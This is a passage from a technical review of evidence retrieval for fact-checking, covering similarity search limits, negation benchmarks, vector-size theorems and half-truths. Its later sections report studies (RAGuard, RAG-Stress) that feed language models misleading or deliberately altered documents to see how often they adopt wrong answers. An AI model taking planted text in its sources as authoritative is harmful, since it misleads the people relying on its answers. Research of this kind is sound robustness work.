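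The limit for two sentences can be reached. Suppose the statement's two paraphrases have the vectors (0.95, 0.32, 0) and (0.95, −0.32, 0), and the contradiction's two paraphrases have (0.95, 0, 0.32) and (0.95, 0, −0.32). Up to rounding, the similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.9 across the groups, so for each of the four sentences, cosine similarity ranks both sentences that contradict it above its own paraphrase. "Even in principle" is therefore too strong. But a population figure can be worded in a great many ways, and as the number of wordings grows, the average advantage a contradiction can have over a restatement shrinks towards zero, although individual contradictions can still have a larger advantage.

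The inequality caps s but allows it to be far below t. An encoder could therefore place all the contradictions well away from the restatements, which would make the two groups easy to tell apart. But it can't consistently place contradictions closer to a claim than the claim's paraphrases by any useful margin.

Banerjee and Usbeck's test data shows this pattern. They took before-and-after sentence pairs from VitaminC, the dataset of Wikipedia edits, and made queries by translating each sentence into German and back. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the restated one for only 1.2% of queries. The encoder's scores clearly reflected the edits, most of which changed a number, and were higher for the sentence that agreed with the query.

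The proof also assumes that a sentence has the same vector whether it serves as a query or as a passage, which doesn't have to be true. Suppose the encoder gives a statement the vector (0.8, 0.6) and its denial (0.8, −0.6), where the sign of the second number shows whether the sentence affirms or denies. If the system flips that sign in queries only, the statement becomes (0.8, −0.6) when used as a query. Its similarity is then 1.00 to the denial and 0.28 to a restatement. Handling numbers takes a more elaborate method, because 1,200 has no single opposite, but treating queries and passages differently removes the obstacle in general. Banerjee and Usbeck's own search method relies on this. The argument therefore counts against plain cosine similarity with one shared encoder, but doesn't rule out other kinds of vector search.

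### A large test with neutral queries

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested how retrievers score a document before and after one of its facts is reversed. They started with CoverageBench (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026), a collection of search topics, each with the facts that a complete answer should include. A language model, Llama 3.3, wrote a contradiction of each fact and edited documents that supported the original so that they supported the contradiction instead. For example, a passage saying that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection now said that the count "often remains elevated". The resulting dataset, CoverageBench-Negate, has 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents on 284 topics.

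The table shows how often the original document scored higher than the edited one, among pairs where both ranked in the retriever's top 1,000.

| Share of the text changed | BM25 | Qwen3 (dense) | Jina (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 84% | 58% | 56% |
| Over 25% | 61% | 61% | 55% |
| All pairs | 69% | 56% | 52% |

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 separates the original from its near-twin much better than the dense retrievers, scoring 84% while they stay near chance at 56% to 58%. Whether that is an advantage depends on the queries. The study used CoverageBench's topics unchanged, which are requests for reports, open-ended questions and the subjects of whole conversations. For example, a request for a report on childhood infections contains no claim about whether the white blood cell count returns to normal or stays high. Both versions of the document are equally relevant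 to it, so a good retriever should rank them about equally. The dense retrievers' scores are therefore about right for these queries, and it is BM25's higher score that needs explaining.

BM25's preference must come from the words or from the document's length. An edit may remove a word that also occurs in the query, or it may lengthen the document, which lowers its score slightly. A small but consistent penalty could produce the 84%, since the typical gap between the two scores was only 0.13 on the smallest edits. Abrishamchian and colleagues did not test these explanations.

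The benchmark shows that a dense retriever's score depends very little on which version of a fact a document contains, but this doesn't mean that BM25 is better at finding evidence for or against a claim. The typical gap between versions was about 0.01 for both dense models. Some of the pairs are also imperfect. Two people checked 120 of them. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original fact in 88% of cases, and the other in only 58%.

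Abrishamchian and colleagues also added the edited documents to the collection and measured the share of required facts, original and reversed, that appeared in the top 20 results. This share was 21% to 24% lower than in the original benchmark for all three retrievers, partly because roughly twice as many facts had to fit into the same 20 places. An evidence packet has the same problem when a collection contains several accounts of one event.

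### Queries that do take a side

NevIR, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues, tests whether a retriever can choose correctly between two passages that differ by a negation. It contains 2,556 such pairs, with a separate query for each passage. In one pair, both passages say that steel replaced nickel in coins, but one says "except in the United States and Canada" and the other says "throughout" those countries. One query asks which countries replaced nickel, and the other asks which did not. A retriever earns a point for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so random ranking would score 25%. Three people who each tried ten pairs got all of them right.

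van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated most of the original tests, got nearly the same scores, and added newer models.

| How the system compares query and passage | Scores | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted words, including learned weights | 2–10% | SPLADE-v3 |
| One vector for each text | 7–39% | GritLM-7B |
| One vector for each word or part of a word | 13–20% | ColBERTv1 |
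| Reranker reading the query with one passage | 25–65% | Jina reranker v2 |
| Language model reading the query with both passages | 11–77% | o3-mini |

Most of the retrievers scored below chance because they ranked the same passage first for both queries, which earns no points. Random ranking scores higher because it sometimes changes the order between queries. A simple word-counting method scored lowest, at 2%, because of the test's design. Weller and colleagues had barred the query writers from using any word that appeared in only one of the two passages, so counting shared words could hardly help. BM25's good result on CoverageBench-Negate and word counting's poor result here are both weak evidence of how these methods would handle a claim like the one about the town.

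Models that read the query and passage together do better because they can compare "did not replace" with "except in", while a dense retriever must compress about a hundred words into one vector before the query is known. Keeping a vector for every word does not solve the problem by itself. ColBERT keeps a vector for every word, matches each query word to the most similar word in the passage, and adds up the scores. Weller and colleagues found that in all the cases they examined, the passage's negation words were never the best match for any query word, so they had no effect on the total.

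Model size and training also affect the score. In one family of rerankers, the smallest model scored 28% and the largest 51%. Rerankers trained on natural language inference, where negation is common, generally did better than those trained on MS MARCO. GritLM's 39% shows that a single vector can record some negation, though no other single-vector model scored above 23%. o3-mini was an old model by late 2026, so its 77% isn't an upper limit for current models.

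NevIR tests only one kind of contradiction, negation. Petcu and colleagues point out that negation takes many forms, from "not" and "except" to prefixes such as "un-", verbs such as "refuse" and pairs of opposites. Many contradictions contain no negation. Of the Wikipedia edits behind Banerjee and Usbeck's test queries, 61% changed a number, 21% a name, and only 1% added or removed a negation. These edits aren't a sample of false claims, but false claims also often get a number or name wrong. In a deployed system that Frias audited, cosine similarity was worse at distinguishing changed quantities from harmless rewording than at distinguishing negations from it.

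### When both versions reach the judge

A fact-checker can often work with a retriever that ignores whether a passage agrees with the claim, because the retriever only has to find the passage for a judge to compare with the claim. The sentence that gives 1,400 differs from the claim only in the number, so it should rank near the top, and the judge can then detect the difference.

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, measured separately how often retrieval finds the relevant passages and how often it ranks the right one higher. They searched NevIR's test passages with a hybrid of dense, learned sparse and BM25 retrieval. The hybrid scored the right passage above its nearly identical counterpart for only 52% of queries, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet both passages were in the top ten for 2,547 of 2,736 queries, or 93%. When a language model, Qwen3-14B,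 reranked the top 20, it placed the right passage above its counterpart 77% of the time.

They also trained a ranking model only on which passage of each pair was right. It ranked the right passage higher in 57% of pairs, slightly more often than the hybrid did. But it had learned nothing about the surrounding passages and pushed both members of the pair down to around 100th place on average. Both reached the top ten for only 64 queries. The hybrid would be much more useful to a fact-checker, even though the trained model would score higher on a test that looked only at pairs.

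The collection in that study had only 2,081 passages, which makes the top ten easy to reach. Banerjee and Usbeck's results suggest the same for a collection of 41,888. Their ranking measure gives 1 point when the contradiction ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.5 when it ranks third, and nothing when it ranks below tenth. Ranking by cosine similarity scored 0.535 on average, although the contradiction could have ranked first for at most 1.2% of queries. That average is possible only if the contradiction was in the top ten for at least five in six queries.

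Contradictions are easier to retrieve in both collections than on the open web, because each competes with one very similar passage and few others. On the open web, a popular falsehood may appear on dozens of pages. Suppose 50 passages repeat the claim, one corrects it, and all 51 match the claim equally well. A packet of five chosen at random would include the correction only about one time in ten. If the repetitions score even slightly higher than the correction, as agreeing sentences did in Banerjee and Usbeck's test, the packet will never include it. A refutation that doesn't resemble the claim, such as the sentence about Kauai and Fiji, may rank far too low to be included.

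A reranker that handles negation well can still make retrieval worse for fact-checking if its instructions are written for questions rather than claims. Bian and colleagues had Qwen3-14B grade passages from 0 to 4, giving 1 to a passage that contradicted a condition in the query and 2 to one that merely lacked the required evidence. That scale suits a question such as which countries kept nickel coins. But if the query were the claim about the town, it would rank the sentence that gives the population as 1,400 below a passage that never mentions the population.

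Contradictions can also disappear after retrieval, because some systems delete near-duplicates to save space in the packet. Frias tested one such filter from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications with language models. By default, it treats two documents as duplicates when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.95. On Frias' test sentences, it dropped the contradicting document 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder. If a search returned both the 1,200 and the 1,400 sentence, such a filter could remove the 1,400 one before the judge compared them.

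## Why does similarity search miss evidence that is linked to the claim by inference?

A sentence that contradicts a claim usually mentions the same things as the claim. Other evidence bears on a claim only through a bridge fact, a connecting fact that the claim doesn't mention. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, illustrate this with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France", and three passages that support it together:

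- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

The claim names neither Mira nor Alder, so each useful passage shares only one informative word with it. If a word-counting search ignores common words such as "the" and gives "Acme" a weight of 6, "founder" 4, "France" 2 and "born" 1, two useless passages outrank all three useful ones.

| Passage | Words shared with the claim | Score |
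|---|---|---|
| Acme opened an office in France. | Acme, France | 8 |
| The founder of Apex was born in France. | founder, born, France | 7 |
| Mira founded Acme. | Acme | 6 |
| Alder is a city in France. | France | 2 |
| Mira was born in Alder. | born | 1 |

In a large collection, the passage about Mira's birthplace is ranked against every other passage that contains the word "born", and the one about Alder against every other passage that mentions France. Pavlíček and colleagues' system keeps at most 40 candidates from each search, so it could easily miss both. Dense retrieval has a similar problem. The sentence about Apex has the same structure as the claim and nearly the same subject, so its vector is probably closer to the claim's vector than the one for Mira's birthplace is.

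The chain is even harder to find when it refutes the claim. If Alder were in Belgium, the last passage would be "Alder is a city in Belgium", which shares no informative word with the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues' word search returns only passages that contain at least one word from the query, so a search for the claim could not return this passage.

### Sufficient only together

The three passages settle the claim only when taken together. Without the third, Alder could be in Belgium, and without the first, we would not know who Mira is. But a retriever scores each passage separately and returns those with the highest scores.

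Better scoring of single passages can't fix this in general. For example, a claim about where Acme's founder was born might be checked against two collections that both contain the sentences "Mira was born in Alder" and "Tom was born in Brook". The first collection also has a passage stating that Mira founded Acme, while the second has one stating that Tom did. A dense retriever gives each birthplace sentence the same score in both collections, because the claim and the sentences are the same. But only the founder's birthplace is relevant, so whichever sentence the retriever ranks higher, the ranking will be wrong for one of the collections.

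An encoder may have learned who founded a famous company and place a claim about the founder near passages about that person, but it has no such knowledge about an obscure company. A reranker usually has the same limitation, because it scores each candidate against the claim separately, without the passage that makes Mira relevant.

Once a system has read that Mira founded Acme, it can search for Mira by name. This works only if the retriever handles the name well, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that off-the-shelf retrievers have predictable blind spots for particular people, places and other named things. A second search can also displace a passage that the chain needs. Pavlíček and colleagues' packet holds at most eight passages, and after each search the system chooses them again from all the candidates, favouring those that resemble the original claim.

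### Are the vectors too small?

A separate line of research asks whether a vector has enough room to return every combination of documents that someone might need. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower limit on the size of the vectors. (Orion Weller also led the work on the negation benchmark NevIR.)

Suppose a collection has n documents, and every set of k documents must have a query that returns exactly that set. For that query, every document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. All query and document vectors have length 1 and d dimensions.

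Take two different sets, S and T, with document i only in S and document j only in T. The query for S has to score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T has to score j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two conditions gives

(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ

where u stands for query vectors and v for document vectors. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so comparing the volumes gives

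C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. Weller and colleagues calculated the limit for a score gap of 0.2, which they consider roughly standard for existing models. The table shows their results for 10 million documents. Its last column uses a formula from Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, for the largest gap that vectors of any size can guarantee.

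| Documents to return (k) | Least numbers per vector for a gap of 0.2 | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 61 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 521 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 4,257 | 0.03 |

Weller and colleagues warn that the vector sizes required for large k already exceed those that web search engines use. The last column shows that a gap of 0.2 is impossible for any set of 100 or more documents, however long the vectors are, so the requirements behind the largest figures cannot be met.

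Fact-checkers usually need far fewer documents. For the three passages about Acme in a collection of 21 million, the formula requires only 21 numbers per vector, while Karpukhin and colleagues used 768. The theorem also requires a query for every possible combination of passages, including the many unrelated sets that no claim would need. So the theorem doesn't explain why a retriever would miss the Acme chain.

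However, the theorem gives only a minimum, and vectors may need to be larger in practice. Weller and colleagues trained sets of vectors directly on the right answers, with no text involved, to see how many documents they could handle. Returning every pair out of 100 documents required more than 18 numbers per vector, although the theorem's minimum is 4. They estimated from small cases that 768 numbers would be enough for every pair among 1.7 million documents, far fewer than Wikipedia's 21 million passages. But that estimate depends on the training method. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found that a different training loss succeeded with much smaller vectors. They also proved that the vector size needed for the best possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents.

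### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles that each list things a person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes apples?", and each has two correct profiles. The correct profiles all belong to a group of 46 people, the smallest group with enough pairs (1,035) to give each query a different one.

The task is trivial for a person, but the best single-vector models struggled to put 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100. When the collection held only the 46 relevant profiles, the best model still found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. BM25 came close to a perfect score because the query and the profile use the same word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once.

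Weller and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the vectors, and scores did rise with size. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) replied in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that vectors of five numbers can represent all of LIMIT's correct answers. Vectors of 2k + 1 numbers are enough to return any k documents from a collection of any size, if the right documents can outscore the rest by an arbitrarily small margin. That margin can be too small to use. For pairs from a million documents, the construction that Bangachev and colleagues analysed guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is far too small for the precision at which computers normally store vectors. But LIMIT doesn't need such precision, because Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-profile version with vectors of 12 numbers.

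S and colleagues blame the unusual documents instead. Encoders rarely see long lists of unrelated likes in training, and the similarity they learn to measure doesn't match "contains this item". In their experiments, training on similar examples raised the share of correct profiles found in the top ten from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8%, but they trained on items that never appeared in the test, which is harder. S and colleagues' training also cut their model's recall on MS MARCO, the large set of ordinary search queries, by more than 40%.

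Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested the explanation on 20 datasets, including LIMIT, in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026). They kept each collection's document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal vectors found at least 95% of the right documents. Real encoders' query vectors rarely found more than half and often found less than a quarter.

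This result fits the Acme example. There may well be a point in the vector space close to all three passages, but the encoder has to calculate it from the claim alone, and nothing in the claim indicates that Mira or Alder is relevant. A longer vector would have more room, but it would still lack that information.

Vector size may matter more in other searches. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, attributed 40.2% of 500 failed retrievals to vectors that were too small. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that some patterns of relevance require an enormous vector if each text has only one, but only a moderate number of small vectors if each text can have several. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, found that making vectors longer brought diminishing returns on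 tasks like those in training, and sometimes worse results on unfamiliar ones. Using several vectors per text still wouldn't find Mira's birthplace if the system compares each passage only with the claim.

### Links that similarity leaves out

The chain from Acme to France passes through named things, but claims and evidence can also connect through calculation, dates, the range of cases a statement covers, causes or general rules. These invented examples show what a reader has to add in each case.

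| Link | Claim | Evidence | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of entities | The founder of Acme was born in France. | Mira was born in Alder. | Mira founded Acme, and Alder is in France. |
| Arithmetic | The village doubled in size between 2000 and 2020. | It had 800 residents in 2000. It had 1,200 in 2020. | Twice 800 is 1,600. |
| Time | Reyes signed the 2019 contract as mayor. | Reyes first became mayor in 2021. | Nobody can sign as mayor before taking office. |
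| Scope | The ban covers every school in the country. | The order applies only to primary schools. | The country also has secondary schools. |
| Cause and effect | Saboteurs caused the blackout. | Transformers overheated during the heatwave. | Overheated transformers can cut off the power. |
| General rule | The shop legally sold wine to Ana, who is 16. | Nobody may sell alcohol to people under 18. | Wine is alcohol, and 16 is under 18. |

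Similarity search can still find some of this evidence. The sentence about when Reyes became mayor shares a name and an office with the claim, so it should rank well even though the encoder's score doesn't reflect the conflict between the dates. The village's two population figures are also easy to find, but both are needed, and a packet full of passages about 2020 could leave out the figure for 2000.

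The rule about alcohol and the transformer report are harder to find. A law is written for everyone, so it doesn't mention Ana or the shop. The transformer report might never use the word "blackout", and it would count against sabotage without strictly contradicting it.

BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions in 12 subject areas, comes closest to testing such links on a large scale. Its relevant documents help answer a question but often share few keywords with it. Wikum and colleagues trained two encoders on some of the questions. The encoders found 96% and 98% of the relevant documents for those questions, but only 15% and 25% for new questions in the same subjects, so they had fitted the examples without learning how to find evidence for new questions. Wikum and colleagues note that other training methods might do better. The figures also may not apply directly to fact-checking, because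 BRIGHT's queries are questions rather than claims.

### Claims that avoid the evidence's words

Even an honest claim can have a hidden link to its evidence, but a deceptive writer can deliberately make the link harder to follow, and a simple way to do this is to leave out a name. Readers who know which company is meant will still understand that "The founder of a well-known toy company was born in France" is about Acme. In the earlier word-counting example, however, leaving out "Acme" removes the claim's most valuable search term and reduces the score of "Mira founded Acme" to zero.

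A writer can also avoid the source's wording, which can make the source harder to find. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in LIMIT's 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's dense retriever's by 39%.

Researchers reported in February 2026 that rewording claims also cut the accuracy of a complete fact-checking system with web search from 78.7% to 53.7%. A system can try to undo the rewording by rewriting the claim before it searches, but it first has to guess what the claim refers to.

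### Half-truths

A half-truth is literally accurate but misleads by leaving something out. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a statement that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's digital census, which omits that the government would provide them. A search for the claim would easily find evidence of the requirement, and a judge who saw only that evidence would call the claim supported.

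*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as a claim that is factually accurate but omits evidence that would make its implied message much less plausible. In its main example, a politician boasts that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. Official statistics confirm the low rate, but most of the new jobs are part-time or short-term, and many people who have given up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

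If a claim says unemployment is at a record low, the passages most similar to it will report that record low, perhaps dozens of times. Passages about part-time work or people leaving the labour force discuss a different statistic, and they matter only because the claim implies that workers are doing well. A retriever that searches for the claim's words can miss these passages because it doesn't search for what the claim implies.

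Tang and colleagues built PolitiFact-Hidden, a dataset of 14,994 political claims, to test whether models can recognise half-truths. They combined PolitiFact's "Mostly True" and "Half True" ratings into one label and took the evidence from PolitiFact's articles, leaving out the paragraphs that explain the ratings. They tested several existing fact-checking methods, most running on GPT-4o-mini or GPT-3.5. The table shows results for the half-true label.

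| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC (splits the check into subtasks) | 6.9% | 18.2% | 0.10 |
| HiSS (splits the claim into smaller claims) | 37.9% | 53.7% | 0.44 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 63.8% | 45.0% | 0.53 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 66.8% | 55.3% | 0.61 |
| Step-by-step prompting with TRACER | 79.3% | 48.5% | 0.60 |

HiSS missed more than 60% of the half-truths even though a journalist had gathered the relevant context. A system that had to find this context itself would probably miss more. HiSS' overall accuracy of 78.3% is a poor measure of this weakness because 75% of the test claims were false.

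TRACER, Tang and colleagues' method, adds a second check to an existing fact-checker. It separates evidence the claim mentions from evidence it leaves out, and uses a language model to infer the claim's intended message. It then lists assumptions the message depends on and tests, for each one, whether the message would still be plausible if that assumption were false. Finally, it searches the omitted evidence for sentences that support or contradict the important assumptions.

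For example, HiSS accepted the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the claim was meant to blame Obama's policies, found that rates had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true. Adding TRACER raised the share of half-truths that HiSS recognised from 38% to 67%, without lowering precision. Still, nearly half the claims that the combined system called half-truths had another label.

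AVeriTeC's fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking", also covers half-truths. Pavlíček and colleagues cite results from the second public competition on that dataset, where no system scored above 0.1 on this label. The systems had to find their own evidence as well as judge the claim, so we can't tell from the score whether they failed to find the missing context or failed to use it.

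### Real studies, false conclusions

Some false claims cite a real scientific study that doesn't support them. *Missci* (Glockner et al., 2024) is a dataset of 208 false health claims that fact-checkers had traced to misrepresented studies. It includes short summaries of what each study did, based on the fact-checkers' articles. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou et al., 2024) replaced these summaries with passages from the studies themselves for the 114 claims where that was possible.

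The claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, for example, was based on a study in which chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection in cell cultures. To get from the study to the claim, a reader has to assume that results in cells also hold in people, that hydroxychloroquine works like chloroquine, and that the virus behind COVID-19 behaves like the earlier SARS virus used in the experiment. The study doesn't state that hydroxychloroquine fails to cure COVID-19. The evidence against the claim is in the study's description of its method, in which researchers infected a line of laboratory cells.

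Similarity search was better at finding passages like this than the more specialised models were. Glockner and colleagues had expected such passages to be hard to find, because a ranking model would have to understand how they undermine the claim. Given the claim and the passage it was based on, the INSTRUCTOR encoder ranked an undermining passage first 65% of the time and BM25 62%. Models trained for scientific fact-checking did so 33% to 46% of the time, and random ranking 14%.

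This suggests that similarity can be enough when the right document is already known. A study's method and results share much of their vocabulary and sometimes appear in the same passage. INSTRUCTOR's lead depended largely on passages that contained both the basis for the claim and the detail that undermined it. The test also searched within one study, so it doesn't show whether similarity search could find that study, or a better one, among millions of documents.

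Finding the passages didn't lead to the right verdicts. The scientific fact-checking models accepted 37% to 56% of the 84 test claims as supported, although they scored 82% to 91% on the datasets they had trained on. Glockner and colleagues also asked four language models to judge the claims, first from memory and then with the relevant passages, and compared the results with those for 100 true health claims from other datasets.

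| Model | False claims accepted from memory | False claims accepted with passages | True claims accepted from memory | True claims accepted with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4% | 27% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 39% | 47% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 8% | 44% | 69% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 24% | 30% | 59% |

Evidence made every model more likely to accept both true and false claims. For GPT-4, the increase was much larger for false claims. The models probably did well from memory partly because their training data included published fact-checks, which wouldn't exist for a new claim. All four models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may read scientific passages more carefully.

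Prompting the models to look for bad reasoning didn't solve the problem. In preliminary tests, they reported fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones.

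## What happens when the most similar documents are misleading?

The studies behind those health claims were genuine, but people drew the wrong conclusions from them. For many false claims, the retrieved documents are wrong too, because a search for the claim favours pages that repeat it.

A similarity ranking doesn't correct for misleading documents. BM25 and cosine similarity don't use information about who wrote a passage, so the same text gets the same score whether it comes from a national statistics office or an anonymous forum. A forum post that repeats the claim word for word can therefore outrank an official report that describes the subject in other terms. Unlike a plain retriever, web search engines also factor in how trustworthy a site seems.

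### RAGuard

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called RAGuard to measure how much misleading documents harm fact-checking. They took 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates that PolitiFact had rated, left out the middle ratings, and treated the rest as true or false, in almost equal numbers. For each claim, they had GPT-4 write search keywords and used Google to collect up to ten posts from Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post.

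They labelled each post by its effect on GPT-4, which judged the claim using one post at a time. A post counted as supporting if GPT-4 reached PolitiFact's verdict (even when the post helped to refute the claim), misleading if it reached the opposite verdict, and unrelated if it found the post unhelpful. Of the 16,331 posts, 16% were supporting, 11% misleading and 73% unrelated.

A post can mislead the model without containing a false statement. In one case, the model treated a claim and a post as contradicting each other, even though the claim was about 2010 and the post was about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In another, it treated a user's opinion as fact.

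Eight models then judged the claims both from memory and with posts that a dense retriever had ranked as most similar. The prompts warned them that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. In a separate test, they saw only misleading posts. The table shows their accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | From memory | Top post | Top five posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
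| OLMo-1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Every model did worse with search than without it. With five posts, the loss ranged from half a point for o4-mini to 12 points for DeepSeek-R1, and averaged just under 5 points. For 45% of claims, at least one of the five posts was misleading.

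Results are far worse in the last column, partly because every post in that test was chosen for having led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. Only 788 claims had such a post, and they may be harder than average. But the posts aren't misleading only because of weaknesses specific to GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels when it relabelled a sample, and GPT-4o lost less accuracy than any other model except the tiny OLMo-1B.

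RAGuard's collection contains only Reddit posts, so the result shows that searching a poor collection can be worse than not searching. DeVerna and colleagues also used PolitiFact claims, and their models' scores rose steeply when the collection held PolitiFact's own summaries. The scores without retrieval may also be inflated, because the models could have learned some of PolitiFact's ratings in training.

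Four people checked 64 of the claims. Two who knew little about politics did better with the posts than without them, and two with PhD-level expertise in related fields did well either way. Four people are too few for a general comparison with models, but the results suggest that a careful reader can often avoid being misled by the posts.

Zeng and colleagues also tried Corrective RAG, an existing method for handling bad search results. It scores documents for relevance and searches the web when the scores are low. Llama 2 scored 51% without retrieval and 37% with this method. Relevance scores help little here because misleading posts are usually on topic.

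### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published RAGuard results for 2026 models. The closest evidence is *RAG-Stress*, in which Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions instead of claims. For each model, they kept the trivia questions it could answer from memory, then changed one statement in the accompanying document to support a particular wrong answer. One instruction allowed the model to overrule the document with its own knowledge, while a stricter one told it to treat documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken.

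| Model | Adopted the wrong answer when allowed to overrule | Adopted it under the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8% | 20% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (average) | 25% | 37% |
| Four models trained as search agents (average) | 38% | 48% |

The newest large models were misled much less often than the small ones, though the instruction strongly affected them too. The models trained to search were the easiest to mislead, but Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether that training was why. In a smaller test on two 8-billion-parameter models, the strict instruction made them adopt false answers 10 to 14 percentage points more often without clearly helping them correct their own wrong answers.

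The models could already answer all of these questions. For a claim about last week's events, a model has much less information to weigh against a false document.

### When nobody has denied the claim yet

Searching only reliable sources doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may contain nothing against the claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers looked into the claim, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. They refuted it by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

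To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues read PolitiFact and Snopes fact-checks of 100 false claims. They set aside 25 claims that required other skills, such as spotting a doctored image, and sorted the rest by the main way the fact-checkers had refuted them.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that its source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence against the claim itself | 20 |
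| Showed that its source was not credible | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on experts' statements | 1 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. A claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts was a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation doesn't deny any spying, so it counts against the claim only if the reader knows the claim is based on it. Another claim, that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin, came from a satirical article. A similarity search would easily find that article, and a judge that didn't recognize the satire would treat it as support.

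A claim's text alone often isn't enough to identify its source. One false claim said a protest in the Netherlands was against COVID-19 measures, when the protesters were objecting to gas extraction. A report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if both describe the same event, and a system that compares their contents will classify them as different events. Journalists get around this by tracing the post to its origin. Glockner and colleagues argued that the systems of the time couldn't do the same, because they searched using only the claim's text. An agent that can open links and follow a post to its origin isn't limited to that text.

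The sample was small, and some fact-checks used several methods at once, so the exact shares are rough.

### Fact-checks that leak into benchmarks

Once fact-checkers publish an article on a claim, a search easily finds it, as with the PolitiFact summaries. If researchers collect a benchmark's evidence after that, a system can do well by copying the article's verdict. But when a false claim first spreads, no such article exists, and the closest matches may all be pages that repeat the claim.

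Glockner and colleagues checked whether the evidence in 16 datasets was sufficient to refute the false claims and had not leaked from fact-checks. Ten used real-world false claims, and none met both conditions. Two had sufficient but leaked evidence, five had unleaked but insufficient evidence, and three had evidence that was both leaked and insufficient. The other six used false claims produced by researchers or their tools, which make it much easier to guarantee contradicting evidence. Glockner and colleagues also found that models trained on MultiFC, a large dataset of real claims, depended on leaked evidence. A year later, AVeriTeC introduced a rule against pages newer than the claim, which is meant to prevent such leaks.

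### When the documents disagree

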